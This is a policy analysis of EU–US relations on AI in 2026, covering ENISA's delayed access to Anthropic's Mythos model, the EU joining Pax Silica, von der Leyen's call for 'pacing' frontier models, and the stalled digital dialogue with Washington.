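Despite the San Francisco meeting of 18 June, the Commission still lacked Mythos on 1 July, Axios reported. Regnier said it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. This was a sensible fallback and shows the value of having more than one supplier, even when both are American.

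About 100 days passed between Anthropic's promise and the 10 September announcement. The export controls ordered in June were in force for only 18 of those days, so they explain only part of the delay. Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government in July, which may account for some of the remaining ten weeks. The EU may also have had its own security or legal conditions. Without a public explanation, it is impossible to say who caused the delay.

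By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not yet use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). An older model is still useful because the flaws it finds are real, but an attacker with a stronger model might find others that ENISA missed. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, BDM reported, so it had a second model for comparison.

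The access was timely because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act was due to require manufacturers, from 11 September, to report actively exploited flaws through a platform run by ENISA. ENISA's staff could use a strong model to judge how serious a reported flaw is and whether the same mistake appears in other products.

ENISA mostly advises the EU and helps national agencies work together. It does not run the defences of individual banks or hospitals, so they benefit only if ENISA shares its findings or Anthropic gives them access separately. One agency's permission to test a restricted model is much less than von der Leyen had asked for, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw that permission.

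Her speech may have helped keep up the pressure, but the talks were with a company and had begun about two months earlier. Anthropic had also promised the access before she spoke.

### Pax Silica and joint investment

Axios reported that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in the week after the summit. Members sign a short political declaration, which the first of them adopted in December 2025. They agree to cooperate on supply chains, look for opportunities to invest together, and keep sensitive technology away from countries they consider a threat.

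Assuming the EU signed the same text, it took on no legal duties and gained no right to buy American chips or use American models. The US could later ask members to limit what they sell to China, and the EU would be under more pressure to agree. That would be awkward for the EU because its member states issue the export licences; the Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML can ship a machine.

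Von der Leyen's speech is very unlikely to have caused the EU to sign, even though the EU signed within days of it. Washington had been pressing the EU to join since the spring, and getting the member states' backing usually takes more than a week.

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for Cohere, described to Axios the attitude behind such decisions. Governments would join Pax Silica and work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". This fairly describes what the EU did in the second half of 2026.

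Von der Leyen's call to "invest together" had led to less. By early December, neither the EU nor the US government appears to have announced a joint fund, research programme or computing centre. American companies continued to invest in European data centres, as they had for years before the summit.

The new public initiatives were European. On 2 December, Macron's office announced EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance European research on sovereign AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The same day, it published a "Paris call" for European technological and industrial leadership, which is easy to confuse with November's safety declaration. Both fit von der Leyen's plans for technological sovereignty better than they fit her offer to the United States.

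Her request to spread AI in industry and healthcare also led to no known joint programme. The two sides already had ten shared principles for using AI to develop medicines, which the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration published in January 2026. These are non-binding guidance for companies and regulators, but they are much more specific than anything on healthcare that followed the lunch.

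### Her call for "pacing"

Three months after Évian, von der Leyen was emphasising different partners. In her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 16 September, she called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews. Its summary does not name the United States.

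"Pacing" is ambiguous, and Euronews' editions translated it differently. In the German headline, von der Leyen demanded a brake on the most advanced models, which implies that developers would train or release new models more slowly. The French headline used *encadrer*, to set a framework or limits for something, which could mean little more than enforcing the AI Act.

The Commission can enforce the AI Act in the EU by itself, but it cannot slow down training in California. The British government has a little more influence, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But an agreement among the EU, Britain and Canada would leave out the governments with authority over nearly all the companies that build frontier models. If von der Leyen meant that AI development should slow down, she needed the US government's cooperation more in September than she had in June.

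"Like-minded countries" could include the United States, so the phrase doesn't show that she had given up on the Trump administration, which had not publicly taken up her offer. She was also speaking to a European audience, some of whom would have disliked another appeal to Trump. The mood had changed too, as warnings about the dangers of AI had caused alarm around the world in the preceding weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg. Carney called for his stability body at about the same time.

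The EU had also made its case to a wider group of countries in July, at the first UN dialogue on governing AI, in Geneva. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior technology official, spoke for the EU and said it worked with others "bilaterally, but also in multilateral fora", according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He also said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information in time and preparing across borders. He may have been thinking of Mythos, the June order or both, but he mentioned neither and did not single out the United States as a partner.

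### Direct talks with Washington

The digital dialogue that the Commission had announced in April was the best chance of a direct result. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in the United States on 1 July to work out what the dialogue would cover, how often the two sides would meet and how senior the participants would be. The expected subjects were frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity.

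In April officials had described the dialogue mainly as a way to clarify disputed policies, so frontier AI seems to have become more important since then. Mythos and the June order are the most likely reasons. Von der Leyen's appeal two weeks earlier may also have helped, and this shift is the most plausible sign of its influence. But the old disagreement over EU legislation remained.

Five months later, neither the EU nor the United States appears to have announced regular meetings under the dialogue or any other AI agreement between them. The upheaval at CAISI that autumn would also have made it harder for the AI Office to find a stable counterpart.
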